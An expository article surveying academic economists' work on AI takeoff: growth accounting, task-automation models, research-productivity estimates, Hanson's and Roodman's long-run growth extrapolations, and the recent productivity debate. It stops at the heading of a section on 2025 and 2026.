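# Academic Economists on AI Takeoff and AI Risk

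## Growth economics and machines that replace labour: the basic ideas

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether that takes days or decades. AI risk is the chance that such systems do great harm, up to human extinction. Most of the writing on both comes from computer scientists, philosophers and futurists. Since the 1990s a few academic economists have also studied them, including Robin Hanson of George Mason University, William Nordhaus of Yale and Charles Jones of Stanford. They ask what would happen to output, wages and human survival if machines could do all the work people now do, including research. They start from the standard theory of economic growth.

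### How economists account for growth

In the standard model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan each published in 1956, an economy produces output from capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and labour, and technology makes the labour more effective. Hoon (2019), in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, writes the model as Y = F(K, AL), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If both K and AL double, output doubles. If only the number of machines increases, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are no more workers to run them. Growth in income per person therefore fades in a country that only adds machines, and in the long run incomes keep growing only if A keeps rising.

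Growth accounting divides the growth of output among capital, labour and productivity. Economists multiply the growth of capital by the capital share (the part of national income that goes to owners of capital), multiply the growth of labour by the remaining share, and subtract both from the growth of output. The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP. Suppose capital grows 3% a year, hours worked grow 1.5%, output grows 3%, and owners of capital receive a third of national income. Capital, labour and TFP then each account for one percentage point of growth. The income shares serve as weights because, in a competitive market, firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output.

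TFP is a residual, so estimates of it change whenever statisticians improve their measures of capital and labour. According to an overview of a Boston Fed conference, early work on Solow's model credited technology with most growth, while later work, such as Dale Jorgenson's, credited it with much less by defining capital more broadly and measuring it better.

The other number that matters is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of capital and labour, produces one unit of output and splits the income equally between them. If its capital then grows to a hundred units while its labour stays the same, the textbook formula with a constant elasticity gives the following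 result.

| Elasticity | Output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 91% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however many machines are added, because the workers become the bottleneck. Each additional machine always adds at least a quarter of a unit of output if the elasticity is 2. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about which row of this table applies.

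Decades of measurement have not settled the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, collected estimates that were mostly below one in a 1961 study by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, about 1.25 in a 2014 study, and 0.7 for American manufacturing in another 2014 study. His own regressions on American business data for 1948 to 2014 gave 1.08 when he assumed that technology favoured neither input, and 0.66 when he allowed a steady bias towards one of them. He concluded that on this parameter "the data speak softly if at all". These estimates also describe only machines that took over some of what workers did. A machine that can do everything a worker does is a perfect substitute, with an infinite elasticity, and the historical data include no such machine.

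### Automation before 1998

Economists worried about machines and jobs long before there were computers. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) wrote of "technological unemployment", which arises when societies find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, which implies growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year, and that people might share out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. He reasoned from compound interest at a steady rate and expected the change to come "gradually, not as a catastrophe".

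Herbert Simon is the more interesting precursor, because he was both a leading economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), which Nordhaus quotes, he wrote that in his own time "computers will be able to do anything a man can do". Yet he expected only "a continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". In a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he defended forecasts of average income of $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046. These figures imply steady growth of about 3.5% a year, which doubles income every twenty years.

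Part of Simon's reasoning rested on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. The sociologist Daniel Bell, replying to critics in The New York Review of Books in November 1965, cited Simon's example, in which computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, so firms will employ proportionally fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) revived a 1960 essay in which Simon placed the human advantage in flexible problem-solving, in the senses and hands, and in legs that can cross rough ground. Simon also reasoned that when a better technology makes production cheaper, competition pushes up either wages or the return on capital. He argued that savers will supply plenty more capital at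 close to the old interest rate, so nearly all the gain must go to workers.

Bell disagreed with the alarmists of the day, who predicted that "cybernation" would cause mass redundancy. Bell argued that if automation were having drastic effects, productivity would be rising fast, but it was growing at about 2.5% a year, its long-run rate. Economists still apply this test to claims about AI.

Nordhaus thinks Simon's two beliefs are inconsistent, and that Simon was wrong to assume capital's share of income would stay nearly constant. If computers could do anything a person can, productivity would probably accelerate a great deal. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something to do, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum wage once a firm can buy another computer to do the same job.

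Paul Samuelson's *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988) showed that the early nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo was right that machinery can lower wages and even reduce total output. Samuelson's example is a robot that lasts one period and does "exactly the work of one man" (quoted in Hoon). Ricardo assumed that population adjusts until wages are at subsistence. Under that assumption, the robot raises the income of landlords and capitalists, but the population shrinks and total wages fall by more than those incomes rise, so total output falls.

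Hoon uses the modern growth model to work out what happens when robots can replace workers. He lets owners convert ordinary machines into robots and back, so both must earn the same return, and a worker can earn no more than a robot. When building robots is profitable, wages drop at once and stay lower permanently. Wealth and consumption keep growing even without technological progress, because owners add robots and machines in fixed proportion and labour never becomes scarce. If the robots instead multiply what each person can do, wages may dip at first but then rise steadily.

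The gloomy result depends on more than perfect substitution. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) show that new technology raises average wages under plausible assumptions. One of these is that investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, which the data support. Hoon's economy has only one good, so this relative price cannot change.

### Zeira's model

A lot of later work on AI builds on the model in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*. Zeira (1998) developed it to explain why output per head differs so much, and for so long, between countries. In the model, inventions save labour but need more capital. They are worth adopting only in countries with high productivity, and adoption then widens the gap between countries.

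Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reduced this to its simplest form. Production consists of many tasks. A task that nobody has automated needs labour, one unit for one unit. Once someone automates it, a unit of capital does instead. If firms assign capital and labour sensibly, total output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where α is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. It is also the capital share. A here multiplies everything, so it is TFP, and g is its growth rate. If society invests a constant fraction of its output, then

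long-run growth of output per person = g / (1 − α)

The formula follows from a feedback loop. Better technology raises output by g. Some of the extra output becomes new machines, which raise output by a further αg, and part of that becomes machines in turn. The total is g + αg + α²g + … = g/(1 − α). With g at 1% a year, income per person grows 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half, and 10% when they do nine tenths. At 10% a year, Keynes's eightfold rise would take about 22 years instead of a century. As α approaches one, the growth rate rises without limit.

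Wages do much better here than under Samuelson's robot. Once α has stabilised, they grow as fast as output per person, because some tasks still need people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. But labour's share of income falls, to a tenth in the last case.

Zeira stressed that automation has been going on since at least the industrial revolution, so α should have been rising for two centuries, along with growth and the capital share. Aghion and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor's 1961 observation that growth rates and capital shares are fairly stable over time. Both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, though by Nordhaus's account labour's share of American income rose gradually from 1929 to 1980 and has fallen since. Nothing in the record resembles the path from 1.5% to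 10%.

The simple formula doesn't fit past growth, so anyone who uses it to predict future growth has to explain what kept growth steady through earlier automation and why that would stop. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's explanation for the steady growth is that people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones. Another is that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, so the tasks that improve slowly hold back overall growth. Economists call these slow tasks weak links, and call the drag on growth the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

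### Machines that do research

In Zeira's model, machines make goods and technology improves by itself. Most talk of takeoff rests on the idea that machines might improve the technology. The mathematician I. J. Good put this idea forward in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965). Good began by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defined it as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good therefore called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

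Good offered no equation for how fast this goes. Growth theory has one, though its authors had human researchers in mind. In the late 1980s Paul Romer and others began to treat knowledge as something an economy produces, and some versions of their models let growth accelerate without limit. According to Nordhaus, empirical economists never took that prospect seriously. Productivity growth had not accelerated, and the models left out diminishing returns to research. Charles Jones put the diminishing returns in, in 1995, and economists call the outcome semi-endogenous growth. In a form common in work on AI it reads

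growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is productivity and S is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger research effort speeds up productivity growth; a value below one means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas get to find as A rises. If β is positive, growth slows when S stays constant, so a society has to keep enlarging its research effort to keep growth steady.

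The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. Along a steady path, productivity A doubles r times for every doubling of research effort S. If r is 2, doubling research effort eventually quadruples productivity; if r is one half, it raises productivity by about 41%.

Now suppose that AI does the research and that effective research effort rises in proportion to A, because better software amounts to more and better researchers. Substituting A for S, the growth rate of A becomes A^(λ−β). When r is above one, the exponent is positive, so every improvement speeds up the next. This is Good's explosion in the notation of growth economics. When r is exactly one, growth is steady. When r is below one, the growth rate falls toward zero. If r is one half, for example, one doubling of A leads to another half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two doublings. Whether a software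 intelligence explosion is possible therefore depends partly on the value of r, which economists have estimated for several technologies.

The substitution makes the strong implicit assumption that research needs only software. If research also needs experiments, chips or human judgement, and more software is a poor substitute for these, weak links again limit progress and an r above one is no longer enough.

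### The question of origin

Good's idea had its greatest following in and around Silicon Valley, and several of the economists who work on it have personal or financial ties there. It is therefore unclear how much of their thinking came from economics and how much from the Valley's culture. This matters because agreement between economists and technologists is stronger evidence if the two groups reached their conclusions separately than if one took them from the other.

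Critics have two names for this culture. The older is the Californian ideology, which the British media scholars Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron defined in Mute magazine in August 1995 as "a mix of cybernetics, free market economics, and counter-culture libertarianism" (Schneider 2025, *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well*). The newer is TESCREAL, an acronym that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for a bundle of ideologies they see behind the pursuit of advanced AI: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

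Both names are polemical. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023), in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology*, call the older one "a buzzword for criticizing the tech industry". The names are also too broad to prove that any particular person was influenced. Free-market economics is part of the Californian ideology, so an economist who trusts markets may have learned to do so in a graduate programme in Chicago, and Silicon Valley may have got the idea from the same place.

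Four narrower checks do better:

- **The question.** Did the author meet the problem in economics, or in futurist writing, a mailing list or a conversation with technologists?
- **The tools.** Do the equations and data come from growth theory and national accounts, or from projections of computing power?
- **The venue.** Did the work appear in a refereed journal or an economics conference, or on a blog or at an event that technologists ran?
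- **The money.** Who paid for the work, and does the author have a stake in AI companies?

On the first three, Zeira is about as independent as an author can be. He was studying the gap between rich and poor countries, and he published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. In a later paper, *Machines as Engines of Growth*, he traced the idea of inventions that replace labour with capital to work by David Champernowne and H. J. Habakkuk in the early 1960s. Simon's question came from his own work with computers in Pittsburgh.

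Aghion and colleagues draw on sources both inside and outside economics. Their tools come from Zeira and Baumol, and they presented the work at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American association of academic economists. But they cite the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Good for the idea of a "singularity".

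## Long-run historical data: growth modes and accelerating world output

The steady growth that Kaldor observed goes back only a century or two. Over the past ten thousand years, growth has accelerated. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years each. Researchers who hope to learn about the future from this acceleration interpret it in two ways. Hanson sees a few long eras of steady growth, with jumps in the growth rate between them. Others see one continuous acceleration since prehistory.

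### Hanson's growth modes

In 1998 Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, estimated world output back to one million BC. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) replaced DeLong's earliest population figures with newer ones and fitted a few exponential curves to the resulting series of 54 data points over two million years. The numbers below come from his May 2000 revision.

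An exponential curve has a fixed doubling time. Hanson's simplest model adds several of them together:

world output = hunting term + farming term + industry term + …

Each term doubles at its own constant pace, and a fast one can start too small to notice. If farming begins as a thousandth of a nearly static hunting economy and doubles every 900 years, it needs ten doublings, or 9,000 years, to catch up. After that, farming determines how fast the whole economy grows. Hanson calls each such era a growth mode.

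The plain sum has hunting output doubling every 230,000 years, farming every 860 and industry every 15. It also needs an awkward extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to imitate the slow start of the industrial revolution. Hanson preferred a version in which an old and a new mode can compete with or complement each other. Hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, so that changeover was sharp. Farming and industry helped each other, so the second one was gradual. His preferred fit has three modes:

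| Mode | Doubling time | Overtook the previous mode | Faster than the previous mode by | Raised output by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times | about 480 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 245 times | about 190 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times | over 580 times |

For hunting, the "previous mode" is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

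To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He estimated the date from how much the economy grew under each earlier mode before the next one arrived. Two of the estimates, 1976 and 1996, had already passed. Others were 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120, depending on the mode and on how he counted the doublings. He also drew an illustrative path in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

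He hedged this more in some places than in others. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a range of one month to four years for the new doubling time and expected the change within about fifty years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

The data include nothing about computers. Hanson proposed them as a possible cause, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Hanson's own model of an economy with machine intelligence. By the checks set out earlier, the data and curve-fitting came from economics, and the proposed cause came partly from futurists.

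### One accelerating curve

The rival reading relies on a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to size, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If an economy of this kind and an exponential one both start at size 1 and double in the first hundred years, the exponential economy takes another hundred years for each later doubling, while the hyperbolic one takes fifty years for its second doubling and twenty-five for its third.

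| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 175 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 199 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 200 | 4 | infinite |

The second economy's doublings take 100 + 50 + 25 + … years. This infinite series adds up to only 200 years, so the economy passes every finite size before year 200. The first economy also passes every finite size eventually, but it is still finite on every date.

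In general, growth rate = s × Y^B, where Y is size and s is a constant. When B is zero, growth is exponential, and when B is one, it follows the table. For any B above zero, size becomes infinite at a finite date. With B at 0.55, for example, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so all of them together take about 3.2 times as long as the first.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to two thousand years of world population and published the result in *Science*. In their fit, population became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a day they evidently chose as a joke. The actual growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

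Michael Kremer proposed an economic explanation for the curve in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so technology improves faster when the population is larger. For most of history, better technology didn't make people richer for long. Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grew until income was back at subsistence. Better technology therefore supported more people, who improved technology faster, so the population growth rate rose as the population grew. Using population figures from one million BC to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22.

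The most careful statistical version is by David Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker (now called Coefficient Giving) whose causes include AI safety. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, moved from population to output and added chance. In rough form his equation is

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

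where δ is a small constant for depreciation. The shocks matter because a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and its size then changes all later growth. With data from 10,000 BC to 2019 he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the actual observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the fitted model predicts. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

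Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast. He thinks the economy could shoot up, most likely because of AI, or collapse. He also simulated a separate model with several inputs and no random shocks. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, output took off and then crashed.

He also argues that steady growth is what needs explaining. Growth is steady in Solow's model because it assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, drops that assumption. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 and double in a generation. Output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each is twice as productive. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, so in the next generation each input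 rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36.

### The ancient figures

Nobody measured output in 5000 BC, so figures for early periods rest on assumptions. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is four million people times $400 a year, a subsistence income. For the years before 1500, he had income estimates for only a few dates and filled the gaps by assuming that income rose in step with population. DeLong took the relation between income and population growth from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War and projected it back a million years. The population figures come largely from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly conceded that they had occasionally guessed.

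Before about 1500, the output series is mostly the population series expressed in different units, so it can't independently confirm what Kremer found in the population data.

The data for the hunting era are weaker. Hanson's hunting mode rests on two population figures from before 10,000 BC. Roodman objects to the first, a genetic estimate of about ten thousand people two million years ago, because it counts only the breeding population from which modern people descend. The second, half a million people around 750,000 BC, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the population density in that paper by the inhabited area and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. The corrected figure is more than twice the four million people of 10,000 BC, which would mean that the hunting economy shrank. Roodman doesn't trust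 the corrected figure either, so he used older figures by Edward Deevey, which Hanson had dismissed as "forty year old speculations".

When Roodman raised and lowered his figures by up to a factor of 2.7 for the most ancient dates, the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. But this test tilts the whole series smoothly in one direction, so it can't show whether growth between 10,000 BC and 1700 rose gradually or in bursts, which is the point in dispute. The early data are also sparse, with the first two observations 5,000 years apart.

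### A sample of two jumps

One of Hanson's three jumps is from the size of animal brains to human output, which are different quantities. That leaves two jumps in human history from which to predict a third. His simpler model, applied in the same way, dates the next growth mode to between 1963 and 2162, with a doubling time between about two and a half weeks and four years.

The quality of the fit isn't strong evidence for modes over a smooth curve. Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for four exponentials and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, but four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. His test on held-out data is more interesting. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. Hanson's preferred model predicted 22-fold growth.

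Roodman's own tests count against a smooth curve. When he fits his model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is above the 90th percentile of its predictions. Three such misses in a row would be very unlikely if the industrial revolution were ordinary noise around a long trend.

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tested the hypothesis that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the level of output until the twentieth century, which would make output follow a smooth hyperbola. He rejected it, and gathered radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. He didn't fully endorse Hanson's growth modes either. Among the alternatives to a hyperbola, he thought it most likely that growth in each earlier era was messy, with a rough ceiling on its speed. He wrote that it would be very surprising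 if a model with one variable and a few fixed parameters could describe ten thousand years of history.

In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, although any B above zero leads to infinity and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. He also complained that almost nobody in the debate, including Hanson and Garfinkel, had stated a statistical model precisely enough for data to contradict it. Another participant argued that three exponentials need more parameters than a hyperbola, so any particular set of three deserves a lower prior probability.

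Roodman conceded that the accelerations may well be episodic, but denied that this makes the future calmer. If a new mode doubles output every week or two, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds. Hanson had not gone that far, and thought the economy would probably reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump. Still, rejecting the hyperbola doesn't rule out another acceleration, as Holden Karnofsky also argues in *A note on historical economic growth*.

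### Growth since 1960

Both models fit recent decades badly, even though these are the best-measured part of the record. A curve with Roodman's exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019, but world output grew about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The model predicts growth from the size of the economy and does not directly account for recent growth rates. It has overestimated growth since 1960, so its predicted date for infinite output has moved later. With data only up to 2000, Roodman's median was 2031, or 2022 with DeLong's figures.

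Hanson's preferred model also predicted too much growth. It had industry overtaking the older economy in 2020, with growth halfway between the two modes' rates, at about 5.5% a year and rising. His estimate of the next mode's speed changes less than one might expect. If the economy now doubles every 19 years instead of every 6.3, a jump of the usual size would still shorten the doubling time to four to seven weeks.

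Defenders have two replies, the weaker of which is that the current slowdown may be a pause. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that a century is short relative to the long-run record. But any period of slow growth can be called a pause. DeLong, who supplied the data for Hanson's modes, argues instead in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013) that the great rupture has already happened, during the long nineteenth century.

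The better reply uses Kremer's own mechanism. From the late nineteenth century, richer families in the leading economies began having fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this ended the feedback loop in which more output produced more people. This explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. By the same logic, growth could accelerate again if machines could do the work of people and an economy could build them as fast as it could pay for them. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly notes that world output can't double much faster than every ten to twenty years without radical changes in fertility, unless machines substitute for labour.

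This reply means abandoning the extrapolation, though. If the loop broke around 1880, a curve that assumes it never broke gives no reason to favour 2047 over other dates. The forecast then depends on whether and when machines can replace human labour, and we can't determine that from Stone Age population figures.

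## Recent productivity data and the economists of stagnation

Several prominent economists argued in the 2010s that fast growth was over, while some researchers extrapolated from ten thousand years of accelerating growth. American labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by over 3% a year from the Second World War to the early 1970s, according to Brookings' *Machines of mind*. After two weaker decades, it recovered to 3.3% a year between 1996 and 2004, then fell to 1.5% between 2005 and 2022, according to the San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026).

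### The case for stagnation

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, popularised the idea of stagnation in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). Cowen thought Americans had lived for three centuries on "low-hanging fruit" (free land, bright but unschooled children, and a run of great inventions) and had used up most of it. In Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock's (2020) summary of this view, good ideas still exist but are becoming harder to develop. Cowen expected the stagnation to end eventually.

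Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was more pessimistic. In a 2012 paper he asked readers whether they would rather have running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, or every gadget invented since but no plumbing. He expected nearly everyone to choose the first. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) estimated that TFP grew about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6% from 1970 to 1994, 1.0% from 1994 to 2004, and 0.4% from 2004 to 2014. Gordon reasoned that a country can install electricity, sewers and engines only once, and that the faster growth before 2004 was a similar one-time gain from installing computers.

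Gordon added four "headwinds" that would hold back most people's incomes whatever happened to innovation: rising inequality, stalled progress in education, an ageing population and government debt. *The coming productivity growth* (2021) reports his view that the slowdown isn't cyclical. Growth might return to the low rates seen before 1800.

In 2013 Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, attributed slow growth to weak demand, reviving the phrase "secular stagnation", which Alvin Hansen had coined in the 1930s. He argued that people wanted to save more than firms wanted to invest, even at interest rates near zero, so the economy ran below capacity. On this account, useful inventions may exist, but firms have too little reason to buy them.

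Only Gordon's argument, if correct, would rule out a takeoff. It depends on his judgement that no future invention will matter as much as electricity did, but a machine that could do all human work would matter more.

### Measuring how hard ideas are to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at what growth costs. They define

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

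and count effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. If a thousand researchers once produced 2% growth a year and it now takes ten thousand, research productivity has fallen tenfold. Many growth models of the time assumed that it never falls, so that a fixed number of scientists could keep an economy growing at a steady rate forever.

The best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This growth rate, roughly 35% a year, barely changed between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Across the whole American economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while TFP growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

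| Field | Research effort rose | Research productivity fell | β | r = 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chip density | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| New drugs | 9-fold | 5-fold | – | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 16-fold | 23-fold | – | – |

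For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in years of life saved, because life expectancy rises by a steady number of years per decade, not by a steady percentage. For cancer, they divided the years saved by the number of published clinical trials. This measure of research productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined, so productivity in a field can improve for a time. In 1985 there were more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial, and by 2006 there was just over one.

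They also examined listed companies, using growth in sales, employment and market value as a rough stand-in for ideas, and found that research productivity fell in more than 85% of the sample. The decline is more certain than its size. The estimated decline for chips ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how they count research by firms that also make other products. For cotton, research productivity improves slightly under the broader measure of research. A later study by Böing and Hünermund, which Nintil cites, used the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

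Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a more basic objection, questioning why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, remarking that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal for chips. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density about three million times, so the average researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. The choice hardly matters for corn, where yields roughly doubled, offsetting only a factor of two in a 52-fold decline in research productivity. TFP for the whole economy roughly tripled, so research productivity is still down more than tenfold when measured by absolute gains.

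A second loophole is that progress might come from inventing new kinds of product, and research of this kind might not have become less productive. The economy-wide figure is meant to rule this out, and it does unless the number of people inventing new kinds of product stayed constant while all other research expanded, which Bloom and colleagues think is unlikely.

This article belongs to economics by the checks on origin set out earlier, although three of its four authors were at Stanford. Its question goes back to Jones's 1995 work and its method to Solow's growth accounting. The Sloan Foundation and the European Research Council funded it, and the American Economic Review published it in 2020.

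### Why the finding serves both sides

The table's β is the one in the research equation given earlier, so research productivity falls by β% for each 1% rise in A. For chips, research productivity fell 6.8% a year while density rose 35% a year, which makes β about 0.2 (6.8/35). For the whole economy, it fell about 5% a year while TFP rose about 1.5%, giving a β above 3. Bloom and colleagues assume that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), so r is 1/β.

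A sceptic about takeoff can point to the first row. A thousandfold increase in research effort, perhaps from a huge number of AI researchers, is about ten doublings. With r at 0.3, these yield three doublings of productivity, so the economy would eventually be about eight times as productive. That change would be extraordinary but finite. If higher productivity then increased research effort in proportion, each round of gains would be less than a third the size of the one before.

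The result is very different for chip density, in the second row, where r is 5. If AI software had the same returns, a feedback loop between software and research would accelerate. But a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. The value of r depends on the units used to measure progress, and the explosive case requires units in which doubling A doubles the research effort. Bloom and colleagues therefore give later takeoff models a useful method and a warning that β can differ more than thirtyfold between fields, but little evidence about the value of β for AI.

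*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that readers from outside academic economics have misunderstood Bloom and colleagues' paper on falling research productivity. Growth can continue as long as research effort keeps growing, as it did for most of the twentieth century. But research effort may stop growing as populations level off, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research effort may already have contributed to the productivity slowdown. Machines that could do research would remove the limit set by population.

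### The productivity paradox and the J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, asked why measured productivity growth had halved in a decade while AI systems were matching people at more and more tasks. They weighed four explanations: the hopes for AI are misplaced, statisticians are missing the gains, a few firms are capturing them at everyone else's expense, or the gains take time to arrive. They favoured the last.

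The lag has some historical precedent. As The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* recounts, factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their floor plans. Personal computers were also common for years before productivity picked up, and much of the 1990s revival came from retailers who rebuilt their logistics around computers.

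In later work the same three economists used the lag to predict that measured productivity first dips and then climbs, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It moves ten of them to retraining staff and reorganising the work around a new technology. Output drops to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the know-how they are building. Two years later all 100 workers are back in production and make 120 units. Measured productivity jumps by a third, and statisticians attribute the whole rise to efficiency, although some of it is the return on an investment that nobody recorded.

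The J-curve is a sensible account of how firms adopt technology, but it is hard to test because productivity would be flat both at the bottom of a J-curve and if the technology were a disappointment. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying in February 2026 that maybe AI has a J-curve effect, but "Maybe not".

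Brynjolfsson bet Gordon that productivity growth in the US private nonfarm business sector would average over 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports a $400 stake and quotes Brynjolfsson calling the wager "more of a reputational bet".

Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet with Gordon. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the last quarter of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. The bet starts a quarter later, which makes little difference. If the figures hold up after revision, Brynjolfsson will win as long as growth averages more than about 1% a year over the rest of the period to the end of 2029. But Gordon could lose without being wrong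 about AI, because the bet counts growth from any cause, including the pandemic's disruptions.

### The dispute over 2025 and 2026

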